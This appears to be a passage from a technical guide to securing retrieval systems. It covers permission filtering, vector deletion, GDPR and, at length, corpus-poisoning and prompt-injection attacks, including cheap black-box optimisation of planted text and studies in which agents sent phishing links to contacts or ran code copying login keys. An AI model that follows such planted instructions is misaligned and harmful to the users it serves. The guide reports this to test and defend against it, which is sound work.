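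Permissions within a tenant are harder to enforce because they differ between employees and change over time. The system can check them before or after ranking. Suppose an employee may read 5% of a company's files, spread evenly across subjects, and the system checks permissions after retrieving the ten closest files. An average of 0.5 files per search pass the check, and about 60% of searches return nothing. The system would have to retrieve about 200 files to have ten left.

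Restricting the search to permitted files from the start is also safer than checking permissions afterwards. With a later check, forbidden text may pass through a reranker, a log or a cache before the system removes it, and a gap in the results can reveal that a matching file exists. But many vector indexes save time by following links between nearby vectors, and a strict filter can cut those links and make the search miss good results. For an employee who can see only a few thousand files, comparing the query with every permitted vector avoids this problem and is still fast.

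An agent has to search with the permissions of the person it is working for. If it uses its own account, which can read everything, and then decides what to tell the user, it relies on the language model to withhold restricted text, and a prompt injection could defeat that safeguard. Permission records also have to be current. If the index copies them once a night, someone who loses access in the morning can still search the files all day.

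### Deleting the vector with the document

If a document is deleted but its vector is kept, an attacker may be able to reconstruct the text from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes recommend matching the access controls and retention policies for vectors to the text they came from. The deadline for deleting a file should therefore also apply to every vector made from it.

Deleting a document's vectors requires a record of where they are. One document may have dozens of chunks, each with its own vector, and copies may exist in backups, semantic caches, an agent's memory and the old index that an operator kept in case an encoder update went wrong. With shadow queries, each text has ten vectors to delete instead of one. Many databases first hide a deleted entry and erase it only when they next reorganise the index, so a vector may still exist after searches stop finding the document.

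Vectors are hardest to delete from backups, because removing one record from a compressed archive is often impractical. An operator can instead encrypt each tenant's or document's vectors with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. Anyone who copied the key or the decrypted vectors earlier can still use them. Deletion removes the document from search results but doesn't otherwise affect search quality.

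### Whether vectors are personal data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The form of the information doesn't matter, so a list of numbers can qualify. Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the technology available.

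An organisation that holds both the text and the vector can usually tell easily whether the vector relates to a particular person. If an email is about a named customer, its vector relates to that customer too, and the organisation can link the vector to the customer through the record's identifier. This is harder to determine for a company that receives only the vectors.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar problem in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It gave some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the Board could link the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the Board had not told the commenters that Deloitte might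 receive their data.

The Court held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that data with the names replaced by codes is not always personal data for everyone, and may not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people. But the Board's duty to tell people about recipients depended on whether the Board itself could identify the commenters when it collected their comments, and the Board knew who they were. The case arose under the separate data protection rules for EU institutions, which use the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

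The ruling did not concern vectors, so applying it to them is an inference. If a hosted database receives vectors with random identifiers, whether it holds personal data would depend mainly on whether the host could reasonably find out who the texts are about. Inversion makes that hard to deny for short texts that contain names, since Morris and colleagues used it to recover 89% of full names from extracts of clinical notes. A host with only the vectors of long technical manuals has a much better argument that it holds no personal data.

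Whether stored vectors count as personal data can change even if the vectors stay the same. In 2023, the leading attack needed millions of text-vector pairs, but by 2026 Zero2Text needed none in advance. Because the legal test considers the available technology, an assessment from 2023 may no longer be sound. Similarly, the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 treats an AI model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data to focus on what each holder can reasonably do to identify someone, so an organisation should check the current wording.

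Until a court or regulator rules on vectors specifically, an organisation should treat vectors of personal text as personal data. That means naming the database host when it tells people who receives their data, including vectors when it carries out a valid erasure request, and signing a data processing contract with a host that acts on its behalf. A theft of vectors alone could also count as a personal data breach, which the organisation must generally report to the regulator within 72 hours unless a risk to people is unlikely. If the breach poses a high risk, the organisation must normally also tell the people affected, but the GDPR makes an exception where encryption or a similar measure has made the data unintelligible to the thief. DAEI would make it difficult to argue that a little random noise meets that standard.

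## Testing whether planted documents are retrieved

Encryption and access rules limit what people can take out of the embedding layer, but they don't stop someone from adding harmful text through a permitted route, such as an email to an agent that indexes its mail.

Researchers measure whether a planted document is retrieved separately from whether the attack succeeds, because a retrieved document may not affect the language model's output. In attack tests, recall at k is the share of queries for which the planted text appears among the top k results. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker's intended effect occurs.

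### The first attacks

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) assumed a strong attacker who had the encoder's weights and a sample of users' questions. The attacker used the weights to find word changes that would move a passage closer to groups of those questions. The researchers then searched with questions the attacker had not seen, and counted a search as a success for the attacker if any planted passage appeared in the top 20 results.

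Ten passages planted in a collection of 2.6 million misled 98.1% of searches on Natural Questions with the encoder Contriever, but only 3.8% with DPR. Planting 500 passages misled at least half of the searches with every encoder in that comparison. The passages also worked on subjects they were not written for. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions misled 94.1% of searches in a collection of financial questions.

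Attack passages built for one encoder misled fewer than 0.5% of searches that used a similar encoder and none that used an unrelated one. They never worked against BM25, and they read as gibberish. Most also contained no message, so they could make search results worse but couldn't steer the answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether planted texts could change a language model's answer. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then plants five texts for that question. Each text must rank among the top results (the retrieval condition) and lead the model to give the false answer when the text is in its input (the generation condition). In the stricter version of the test, the attacker couldn't see the collection or send anything to the retriever or the language model. The attacker copied the question into each text, ahead of a short false story written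 by another model. Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97% of 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

Two comparisons show why a planted text must both be retrieved and lead the model to the false answer. Texts that only repeated the question always reached the top five, but the model gave the false answer just 3% of the time. When the texts were false stories without the question, 48% of them reached the top five, and the model gave the false answer 69% of the time.

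This test is easier for the attacker than many real systems would be, because five planted texts can fill all five places in the results. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among the results. The retrievers and language models in both early studies are also several generations old.

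### One planted text per question

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) limits the attacker to one planted text per question. The attacker cannot see the collection or the encoder's weights, but has black-box access to the encoder and so can send it texts and receive their vectors.

Chang and colleagues divided the planted text into an opening, meant only to get the text retrieved, and the instructions the attacker wants the model to follow. Earlier tests of prompt injection had mostly skipped retrieval by putting the instructions straight into the model's input. Chang and colleagues kept the instructions fixed and changed only the opening. They ran 100 questions on each of 11 public collections, using an open encoder from the GTE family and counting the top five results.

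With no opening, the planted text never reached the top five on any collection. With an optimised one, it nearly always did.

| Collection | Documents | Recall at 5 with an optimised opening |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web search) | 8.8 million | 74.0% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | Under 9,000 | 77.5% |
| TREC-COVID (medical papers) | 171,000 | 87.6% |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 58,000 | 97.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 98.6% |
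| FEVER (fact checking) | 5.4 million | 99.8% |
| DBPedia, HotpotQA, NFCorpus, SciDocs and SciFact | 3,600 to 5.2 million | 100% |

The average over all 11 is 94.1%. Copying the user's question into the text, as Zou and colleagues had done, worked less well here, reaching only about 20% on ArguAna.

Text without an opening scored zero in this test, but the instructions were generic commands unrelated to any question, so there was no reason to expect an encoder to rank them highly. An attacker who writes about the right subject may need neither optimisation nor much skill to get a document retrieved. *CiteShade* (2026) reports that a standard encoder put one-sentence template texts in the top five for 26% to 39% of questions, and texts that a language model had written for the purpose in the top five for 97%. The collection had only about 500 documents, so planted texts might face more competition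 in a larger one.

### How scoring improves a text

An attacker with black-box access, who can query the encoder but not see how it works inside, can improve an opening much as vec2text corrects a guess, because each score shows whether a change helped. The attacker gets the vector of the target question, then sends the encoder many versions of the planted text that differ only in their opening, and ranks the versions by their cosine similarity to the question. The attacker then builds new versions from the best ones and scores those. If the best score rises from 0.40 in one round to 0.47 in the next, the search is making progress.

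This scoring cost $0.21 per target question with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small or Voyage AI's voyage-3.5-lite, and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's text-embedding-v4. The attacker sends the requests to the encoder's provider or runs an open encoder privately, so the owner of the target system sees nothing in its logs until the finished text arrives. Limits on how often people can search that system would not interrupt the scoring.

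### The score of the fifth genuine document

The size of a collection did not predict whether the attack would work. FEVER, with 5.4 million documents, was almost as easy to attack as NFCorpus, with a few thousand. The best predictor that Chang and colleagues found was how well the genuine documents already matched the question. A planted text p enters the top k for a query q when

s(q, p) > s(q, dₖ)

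where s is the similarity score and dₖ is the genuine document that ranked k-th before the attack. With k at 5, the planted text has to beat the fifth-best genuine document.

Suppose a planted text scores 0.78 and the system passes the five highest-scoring documents to the language model. On a subject that the collection covers thinly, the five best genuine documents might score 0.85, 0.80, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.64. The planted text ranks third and displaces the last of them. On a subject with better coverage, the genuine scores might be 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82. The same text then ranks sixth and is not passed to the language model.

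The two fifth-place scores in this example come from the experiments. On NFCorpus, the fifth genuine document's score averaged about 0.64, and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged about 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. A separate study, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), found a similar pattern, with every attack succeeding less often when the collection contained more genuine text relevant to the questions.

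A defender can use this measure without building an attack. The search system already computes the scores, so it can log the fifth-highest score for every real question and list the questions where that score is lowest. On these subjects, one new document could easily reach the model, and the organisation could raise the score needed by adding a few good documents of its own. Scores are comparable only within one encoder. Retrieving more results also lowers the score a planted document needs, since the tenth genuine document scores no higher than the fifth, but the model then reads more genuine text beside the planted one.

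The fifth score is the threshold a planted text must beat to be retrieved. It doesn't measure how high an attacker's text can score, and a better attack may produce a text that scores 0.84 where an older attack's text scored 0.78.

### Changing the encoder

Choosing a newer or larger encoder may not prevent planted documents from being retrieved. Chang and colleagues tested eight encoders on FiQA, from a model of 110 million parameters to one of 8 billion, including three commercial services. Seven returned the planted text every time, and OpenAI's returned it 90% of the time. All the scores in this comparison are multiples of ten, which suggests that each encoder was tested on about ten questions, so the gap between 90% and 100% could be due to a single question.

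Size and price gave no protection on this collection when the attacker built the text for the encoder under attack, but this doesn't show that all encoders are equally vulnerable. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested a different attack on encoders built from language models and found that its success varied substantially with the encoder, the collection and the number of planted documents.

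An attacker who guesses the wrong encoder does worse, but by an unpredictable amount. Chang and colleagues built texts for eight encoders. OpenAI's encoder returned between 0% and 30% of the texts built for each of the other seven. The smallest Qwen3 encoder returned at least 90% of the texts built for any other encoder. Texts built for OpenAI's encoder worked best on other encoders, all of which except Contriever returned at least 60% of them.

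Relying on attackers to guess the wrong encoder would be risky, because they may be able to identify it from search results, as Raelijohn and colleagues showed, and newer attacks depend less on knowing it. *VerTox* (2026) trained a language model to write planted texts against one encoder, then used the texts against others. Against the encoder BGE-base, they had average scores of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.01 or less for three older attacks. They also worked against a commercial encoder from Cohere and against a reranker. *TROPT* (2026) reports success rates of 72% to 76% on MS MARCO against two encoders, one of them an OpenAI model available only through an API.

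Chang and colleagues ranked by vectors alone and did not test hybrid search or reranking, so their near-perfect recall does not carry over to systems that use either. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) provides some evidence on hybrid search, using an attack in which two planted documents had to appear together in the top five results. Vector search returned both documents in 38% of 50 attacks, and adding BM25 keyword search reduced this to zero. When the attack targeted keywords as well as vectors, both documents were returned in 20% to 44% of trials on a small sample of the collection. Tests of a hybrid system therefore need to include planted text that also matches the query's keywords.

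### From a retrieved email to an agent's actions

Chang and colleagues also measured what happened after retrieval. In a plain question-answering system, they planted instructions to give the same answer to every question. The success rate ranged from 10% to 100% across a dozen open language models and the 11 collections.

For the agent tests, the researchers used the mailbox of an employee from the Enron email archive, a public collection of real company mail. They generated ten questions that the employee might ask, such as how a deal is confirmed, and planted one email for each. In one system, a single agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o could search the mail, send messages, look up contacts and run Python code. In a second system, an orchestrating agent divided the same kind of work among several specialised agents. They ran each set of questions five times.

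The table shows how often the attack on GPT-4o succeeded. For the first column of results, the researchers skipped retrieval and placed the instructions directly in the model's input.

| Intended effect | Placed in the input | Question copied into the email | Optimised opening | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the attacker's answer | 4% | 14% | 2% | 16% |
| Forward a phishing link while sending an email | 77% | 38% | 66% | 84% |
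| Send a phishing link to every contact | 100% | 99% | 92% | 98% |
| Run the attacker's code, single agent | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Run the attacker's code, several agents | 58% | 56% | 72% | 80% |

The code in the last two rows copied the user's private login keys. A single agent almost never ran it, but the multi-agent system ran it in up to 80% of runs. Chang and colleagues suggest this happens because each agent sees only part of the task. The agent that runs code receives a script from another agent and treats it as trustworthy, without seeing the planted email or the user's question. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, also ran the code more often in the multi-agent system, though the difference was smaller.

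This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the researchers also rewrote the planted instructions for the multi-agent system. A cleaner test would keep the instructions the same and show the code-running agent where the script came from.

Better retrieval explains little of the jump. In both code tests, an email that merely copied the question reached the top five every time, as did the optimised ones. When the researchers placed the instructions directly in the input, the success rate still rose from 2% to 58%. The remaining difference between 58% and 80% is uncertain because the 58% figure varied by about 18 points between repetitions. The optimised opening clearly improved retrieval only in the forwarded phishing link task, where emails with a copied question reached the top five 56% of the time.

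OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with newer models, so these percentages don't describe current agents. The differences between rows are more likely to last. With the same mailbox, the same model almost always refused to run harmful code on its own, but sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in at least 92% of runs. Sending email is an ordinary part of its work, so an instruction to send another may not look dangerous. Testing only one kind of harmful action could therefore be very misleading.

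High recall of planted pages can also occur without measurable harm. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, planted pages that reached the top ten in 85% to 94% of cases, depending on the search method. They gave two small language models the results from 104 cases in which the page had reached the top five. They confirmed no case in which a model carried out the planted task, although a few answers were too unclear to judge. Some of the models' failures may have come from limited ability rather than resistance to the instructions. In five answers that at first looked like obedience, the model had failed to apply the simple cipher the instructions asked for, which a more capable model might have applied correctly.

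### Measuring the retrieval stage alone

When an attack fails in an end-to-end test, it can be hard to tell which stage stopped it. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026), a study by an overlapping team, measured only what the retriever returned, without a language model. The team used 623 questions from SciFact and NFCorpus and planted five documents for one question at a time. Those five made up only 0.10% to 0.14% of the collection.

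The experiment tested which part of a planted document gets it retrieved. Some documents contained only the user's question, and others contained the question followed by harmful instructions. Control documents contained the question followed by harmless text of the same length as the instructions, taken from unrelated documents in the collection. If the instructions themselves helped get documents retrieved, the documents containing them should have done more damage than the controls.

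With BM25, the harmful instructions and the harmless control damaged the rankings almost equally, and nearly all of the damage came from copying the question. Latent semantic analysis, an older statistical method that also represents texts as vectors, was more sensitive to the added text. On NFCorpus, its ranking quality was 0.037 lower with the harmful instructions than with the harmless control. But the harmless text also changed the rankings, so the difference may reflect subject and vocabulary rather than the presence of instructions.

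The main tests did not use a neural encoder, and the researchers' "hybrid search" combines BM25 with latent semantic analysis. They ran a shorter check with BGE-small, a compact modern encoder. Documents containing only the question reached the top ten for every query in both collections, and nDCG@10 on SciFact fell from 0.713 to 0.269. With the harmful instructions added, it was 0.271. On NFCorpus, the instructions made the attack slightly weaker.

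A retriever can return planted text and genuine evidence together, so Sung and colleagues counted how often each combination occurred. These are the results for their hybrid search.

| What the top ten contained | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine evidence and planted text | 54.7% | 54.5% |
| Planted text but no genuine evidence | 45.3% | 36.5% |
| Genuine evidence and no planted text | 0.0% | 0.6% |
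| Neither | 0.0% | 8.4% |

The second row makes the attack look more damaging than it was, because the search often missed genuine evidence even without the attack. On the clean collections, genuine evidence reached the top ten for 66.3% of SciFact questions and 62.2% of NFCorpus questions. The attack lowered these figures to 54.7% and 55.1%. It removed all genuine evidence from the top ten for about 12% and 7% of questions, while planted text reached the model for nearly all questions. In most cases, a language model could have compared the planted text with genuine evidence.

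On SciFact, a single planted document reached the top ten every time. Planting five documents instead of one mainly displaced evidence, lowering nDCG@10 from 0.328 to 0.183. A test that records only whether planted text appears would miss this drop.

The attacker did not need to know the whole question. Among 162 longer SciFact questions, planted documents containing two randomly chosen words from the question, about a fifth of its useful words, reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. Documents with four words did so 89.5% of the time. People in the same company tend to ask about the same few things in similar terms, so an outsider could probably guess that many words of a common request.

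### A test procedure for defenders

Like the test for safety training, this one needs an isolated copy of the real collection and the live system's settings, including its chunking, filters and reranker. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute. *Confundo* (2026) notes that many attack studies used documents so short that the system never split them into chunks. Chang and colleagues' results show that retrieval of a planted document depends heavily on the genuine documents that compete for each question. A small sample of the collection would remove many of those competitors and make the system look more vulnerable than it is.

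Testers should plant texts by the route an attacker would use. For an email agent, they can send messages to a test mailbox and let the ordinary indexing process handle them. This also shows whether the process strips or rejects anything.

The best test queries are real questions from the logs, with personal details removed. The set should include common requests, questions whose fifth-ranked result has a low score, and questions that lead to risky actions. Agents often reword a request before searching, so testers should record the query that reaches the retriever. A couple of hundred questions are enough for a first estimate. If 60% of 200 planted texts reach the top five, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way.

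For each question, testers can write three texts of similar length:

- an ordinary, harmless message on the same subject;
- a message that copies the question and continues with harmless text;
- a message that copies the question and continues with a test instruction.

The test instruction should have a visible but safe effect, such as adding a made-up reference number to the reply. Comparing the first two texts shows how much copying the question helps, and comparing the last two shows whether the instruction affects retrieval. Optimised texts are a more demanding test, but an organisation can leave them to specialists and begin with copied questions, which need no special tools. If texts with copied questions already reach the top five most of the time, optimisation can add little.

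Testers should plant one text at a time and remove it before the next question. Otherwise, texts written for other questions start to appear in the results, as they did when Sung and colleagues planted documents for every question at once. For each question, testers record whether the planted text reached the top k results and whether any documents marked in advance as genuine evidence remained there, and compare both with a search of the clean collection. It's also worth running some unrelated questions, because in Thornton's test on Wikipedia articles, the planted documents came back for at least 92% of harmless queries. That would disrupt far more searches than intended, but it would also make the attack easier to notice.

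The last stage is to run the whole agent, with dummy accounts and tools that record actions without carrying them out. Placing the planted text directly in the model's input is a useful comparison but can't replace this run. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods for attacks that alter a product description so that a shopping assistant recommends the product. A plain command to ignore other instructions succeeded 43.5% of the time when placed directly in the input, but 14.7% when it had to pass through retrieval and reranking. Another attack's success rate rose from 49.5% to 53.5% because its text repeated the shopper's query and the retriever ranked it higher.

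The overall success rate is the product of two rates:

P(effect) = P(retrieved) × P(effect given retrieved)

The table shows how the results might look for the hypothetical email agent, with 200 questions.

| Planted email | Reached the top five | Questions that lost their last genuine source | Agent followed the test instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, harmless | 44 | 2 | Not applicable |
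| Copied question, harmless text | 122 | 14 | Not applicable |
| Copied question, test instruction | 120 | 14 | 6 |

Here the copied question mostly explains why the planted document is retrieved, since the harmless version reaches the top five as often as the one with the instruction. The overall success rate is 6 in 200, or 3%, which is the 60% retrieval rate multiplied by the 5% rate at which the language model follows the instruction once it is retrieved. Halving either rate would halve the total. A newer language model could raise or lower the 5%, but the 60% would stay the same until someone changed the collection or the search.

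The 14 questions that lost their last genuine source need attention even if the agent never follows an instruction, because no genuine source would be left to contradict a false statement in the planted email. Testers can plant a harmless false fact, such as the wrong opening hours for an invented office, and count how often the agent repeats it.

If the agent follows no planted instructions in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 200 trials that is 1.5%, which may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a misworded reply, but not if the agent reads thousands of outside emails a day and can make payments. Testers should run more trials for the actions that are hardest to reverse, and try several kinds of action, since GPT-4o responded so differently to code and to email. They should repeat the test after any change to the encoder,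 the language model, the value of k or the list of people who can add text.

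## Choosing defences against planted documents

A defence can stop a planted document at four points: before the system indexes it, while the retriever ranks it, after retrieval but before the model answers, or after somebody notices harm. Most published defences work well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Results against attackers who know about the defence are scarcer and usually worse, but they better predict how it will perform in use.

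### Before indexing

The simplest defence is to keep untrusted text out of the index. A company can let only a few employees add to its handbook, or put mail from unknown senders in a separate index that the agent searches only on request. An attacker who knows the rule still can't get around it without taking over a trusted account. But the agent will miss the first message from a new customer.

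If outsiders must be able to add text, a filter can look for signs of tampering. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ]

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave each token based on the ones before it. A perplexity of 143 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 143 equally likely tokens. Many early attacks produced gibberish, which has high perplexity.

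In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) tested the perplexity filter using GPT-2, an older language model. Unaltered documents had an average perplexity of 143. On Natural Questions, documents with gibberish optimised for the encoder Contriever scored 989, and those optimised for another encoder, ANCE, scored 5,726. But documents with a copied question scored only 119, and documents that a language model had rewritten fluently scored 74. A filter strict enough to block these would also block the average genuine document. Chang and colleagues likewise found that perplexity filtering worked against their planted texts only until the attacker adapted.

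A language model can also reword every document before indexing, to remove phrases that an attacker chose for their effect on the encoder. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests, this worked against gibberish but failed against copied questions and fluent rewrites. It also takes a lot of compute, because the model they used has 70 billion parameters and would have to process the entire collection.

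### Hybrid search

Many systems already combine keyword and vector search, which stops some attacks without further changes. With reciprocal rank fusion and the usual constant of 60, a planted text that ranks first in the vector list but is missing from the keyword list scores 1/61. A genuine document that ranks r-th in both lists scores 2/(60 + r), which is higher whenever r is below 62. A text written only for the encoder can therefore rank below dozens of genuine documents.

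This fits Thornton's result, in which hybrid search blocked every attack aimed only at vectors. *RAGuard* (2026), which tests a layered defence, adds some evidence about keyword search alone. Its planted texts, which were false rewrites by a language model, succeeded on up to 10.1% of the attackable questions with an ordinary encoder. With BM25 keyword search, they succeeded on none until the poisoning rate reached 30%, when they succeeded on 1.1%.

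Sung and colleagues found that an attacker who knows about the keyword search can often get past it by copying a few words from a likely question. Hybrid search is still a good default because it often improves ordinary results too, but it won't stop a sender who can guess what the mailbox's owner will ask.

### Chunking and reranking

Chunking and reranking are also commonly used for reasons unrelated to security. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much protection these steps give. The study tested three earlier attacks and a new one designed to survive both steps, using three question sets and six language models. The table shows the range of attack success rates.

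| Attack | Vector search alone | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three earlier attacks | 84% to 96% | 12% to 37% |
| Adapted attack | 90% to 96% | 89% to 96% |

Chunking weakened the earlier attacks by splitting up their wording. When Nie and colleagues cut documents into chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk typically kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the question. The reranker then gave higher scores to passages that answered the question directly, which many of the planted chunks did not.

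The adapted attacker had an open reranker similar to the target's but did not know the exact chunk size. The adapted attack still succeeded 70% to 77% of the time against the most protective arrangement, which encoded the whole document before dividing it into chunks of 128 characters. It succeeded 65% to 86% of the time against four published defences that check the retrieved texts or compare them with the model's own knowledge.

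These results also show why an organisation should test its own pipeline against adapted attacks. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, one well-known earlier attack succeeded 13% of the time after chunking and reranking, while the adapted attack succeeded 92% of the time. A team that tested only the earlier attack would wrongly conclude that its reranker had nearly solved the problem.

### RAGPart and RAGMask

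Pathmanathan and colleagues designed two defences for the ranking stage. RAGPart relies on the fact that encoders tend to give part of a document a vector similar to that of the whole. It splits each document into N fragments, encodes them separately and averages the vectors of every group of k fragments. With five fragments in groups of three, each document gets ten averaged vectors. The system searches each of the ten databases these form and keeps the documents that appear in the most result lists.

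Suppose an attacker has altered a of the N fragments, and that an average needs at least two altered fragments before the retriever ranks it highly. The number of averages the attacker controls is

C(N, k) − C(N − a, k) − a × C(N − a, k − 1)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k fragments from N. With N = 5, k = 3 and a = 2, this is 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, so the genuine documents win the vote. With a = 3 it is 10 − 0 − 3 = 7, and the guarantee no longer holds.

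RAGMask assumes that a planted document ranks highly because of a few words. It retrieves more documents than it needs, hides a short stretch of each one and recomputes its similarity score. If the score falls by more than a set amount, RAGMask deletes that stretch. It repeats this along each document, then reranks the cleaned documents.

The next table shows how often each system returned at least one genuine document and at least one planted document for questions from Natural Questions. The planted documents are the fluent rewrites, which were usually the hardest to stop.

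| Encoder | Genuine: no defence | Genuine: RAGPart | Genuine: RAGMask | Planted: no defence | Planted: RAGPart | Planted: RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 79% | 3% | 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 70% | 5% | 7% |

Both defences kept out most planted documents, but they also made the system worse at finding genuine ones, by more than the "minimal drop" the researchers described. Averaged over the four encoders, RAGMask found a genuine document 13 percentage points less often than the undefended system. RAGPart found one 25 points less often, which means losing about a third of the searches that used to succeed, and few owners would accept that.

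The RAGMask columns may also combine two configurations, because the researchers list a mask of one token for the genuine results and ten tokens for the planted ones. Their tests on financial questions show the trade-off more clearly. With a strict threshold and a ten-token mask, the planted figure fell from 95% to 7% and the genuine figure from 74% to 66%. A looser threshold kept the genuine figure at 73% but let planted documents through for 28% of questions.

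Each method needs extra computation. RAGPart stores ten vectors per document in this configuration. RAGMask runs the encoder again during the search. If it checks ten documents of 500 tokens each, hiding ten tokens at a time, it runs the encoder 500 more times for one question.

Neither defence was tested against an attack optimised to beat it. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that beating RAGPart's averages would require vectors of unusual length, which a database could detect, but they didn't test this. A more basic limitation is that their planted documents all began as irrelevant text with something added to attract the retriever. A document that puts Mount Everest in Spain is naturally close to a question about where Everest is, and the researchers accept that no defence at the retrieval stage can recognise it as false. The same applies to a phishing email about the invoice a user is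 asking about.

Chang and colleagues tried two simpler changes. Paraphrasing the query reduced their attack's recall by less than 10 percentage points on most collections, and random masking had little effect.

### ProGRank

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, look for a different sign that a planted text depends on a few words. For each query and passage, their system runs the encoder 20 times, randomly hiding words or switching off parts of the network. Each time, it computes a gradient g, which measures how the similarity score would respond to small changes in a few of the encoder's parameters. It then checks how well the gradients agree:

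consistency = |average of g| / √(average of |g|²)

Consistency is 1 for identical gradients, 0.71 for two gradients of equal length at right angles, and 0 for two of equal length in opposite directions. The system lowers the scores of passages with low consistency and applies a second penalty to passages whose gradients sometimes stray far from the average.

A language model judged whether three attacks succeeded on three question sets. On average, they succeeded 76% to 91% of the time without a defence and never with ProGRank. When the attacker adapted to ProGRank, the average success rate was only 2% to 3%, or 2% to 5% by a simpler count of answers containing the attacker's phrase. No other defence discussed here did as well against an informed attacker. However, the retriever chose from only 50 genuine passages per question, and Yin and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a full-sized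 collection.

ProGRank took 4.7 seconds per question. On unattacked questions, it lowered the answer score from 0.440 to 0.304 for HotpotQA and from 0.235 to 0.202 for MS MARCO, but raised it from 0.175 to 0.225 for Natural Questions. It also requires the encoder's weights, so customers of a hosted encoder would have to compute the penalties on a substitute model.

The same experiments show why a developer's own results need a second test. RAGuard trains the encoder on poisoned examples and adds later checks. In *RAGuard*'s own evaluation at a poisoning rate of 10%, no measured attack succeeded against the full defence, and ordinary retrieval barely changed (0.314 against 0.318). But each condition had only 33 to 190 attackable questions, so the true success rate could be as high as roughly 2% to 9%, depending on the condition. When Yin and colleagues tested an earlier version of RAGuard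 against stronger attacks, the attacks succeeded 31% to 39% of the time, and each question took about two minutes.

### Checking the retrieved texts

After retrieval, the system can compare the texts with each other. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, use the fact that several planted texts making the same false claim tend to resemble each other more than genuine sources do. GuardRAG retrieves ten texts instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by the distances between their vectors. It then scores each group of three or more:

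suspicion = cos(query, group centre) × log(size + 1) / spread

The spread is the average distance from the texts to the centre of their group. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score and gives the remaining texts to the language model.

In one example, the question was what title goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel's father won in a 1992 vote by a football statistics body. Five planted texts gave the answer "World's Best Defender". Each was within 0.37 of its nearest neighbour, while no other text had a neighbour closer than 0.61. GuardRAG set its threshold halfway between those two distances, grouped the five planted texts and removed them. The model then correctly answered "World's Best Goalkeeper".

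GuardRAG did worse on a question about which Pennsylvania county contains the borough of Macungie. Five planted texts named the wrong county and four genuine ones named the right one, but all nine were so similar that GuardRAG removed them, leaving only a page of apartment listings. The model still gave the right county, but had no source to support it.

GuardRAG reduced the attack success rate on the older model Llama-2-13B from 77% to 6% on HotpotQA, with five planted texts per question. An attacker who had feedback from the defence raised the success rate to 23% and lowered the share of correct answers to 64%, from 88% under the ordinary attack. Each question took 7.7 seconds on average. Without an attack, accuracy fell from 90% to 72% when several genuine texts gave the same facts in different words.

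Jiao and colleagues also compared GuardRAG with other defences and found that InstructRAG, which has the model explain how the retrieved texts support its answer, made GPT-4o more vulnerable. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 23% to 40% of the time without a defence and 78% to 87% of the time with InstructRAG. A defence that helps one model can harm another, so an owner should test it with the model the system uses.

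GuardRAG never removes groups smaller than three, so it cannot remove a lone planted text. If three genuine emails agree about a supplier's bank details and one planted email contradicts them, GuardRAG could even help the attacker by removing the three genuine emails. It is therefore unsuitable for a mailbox, where replies repeat earlier messages. It fits web search better, where an attacker can publish many pages supporting one claim.

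*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that also looks for repetition. It measures how strongly each word in the retrieved texts pushes the language model towards an answer, and raises an alert if the same influential words recur across several texts. It runs before the model answers. With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. In a test on only 17 questions whose genuine sources strongly agreed, the false alarm rate was 39%.

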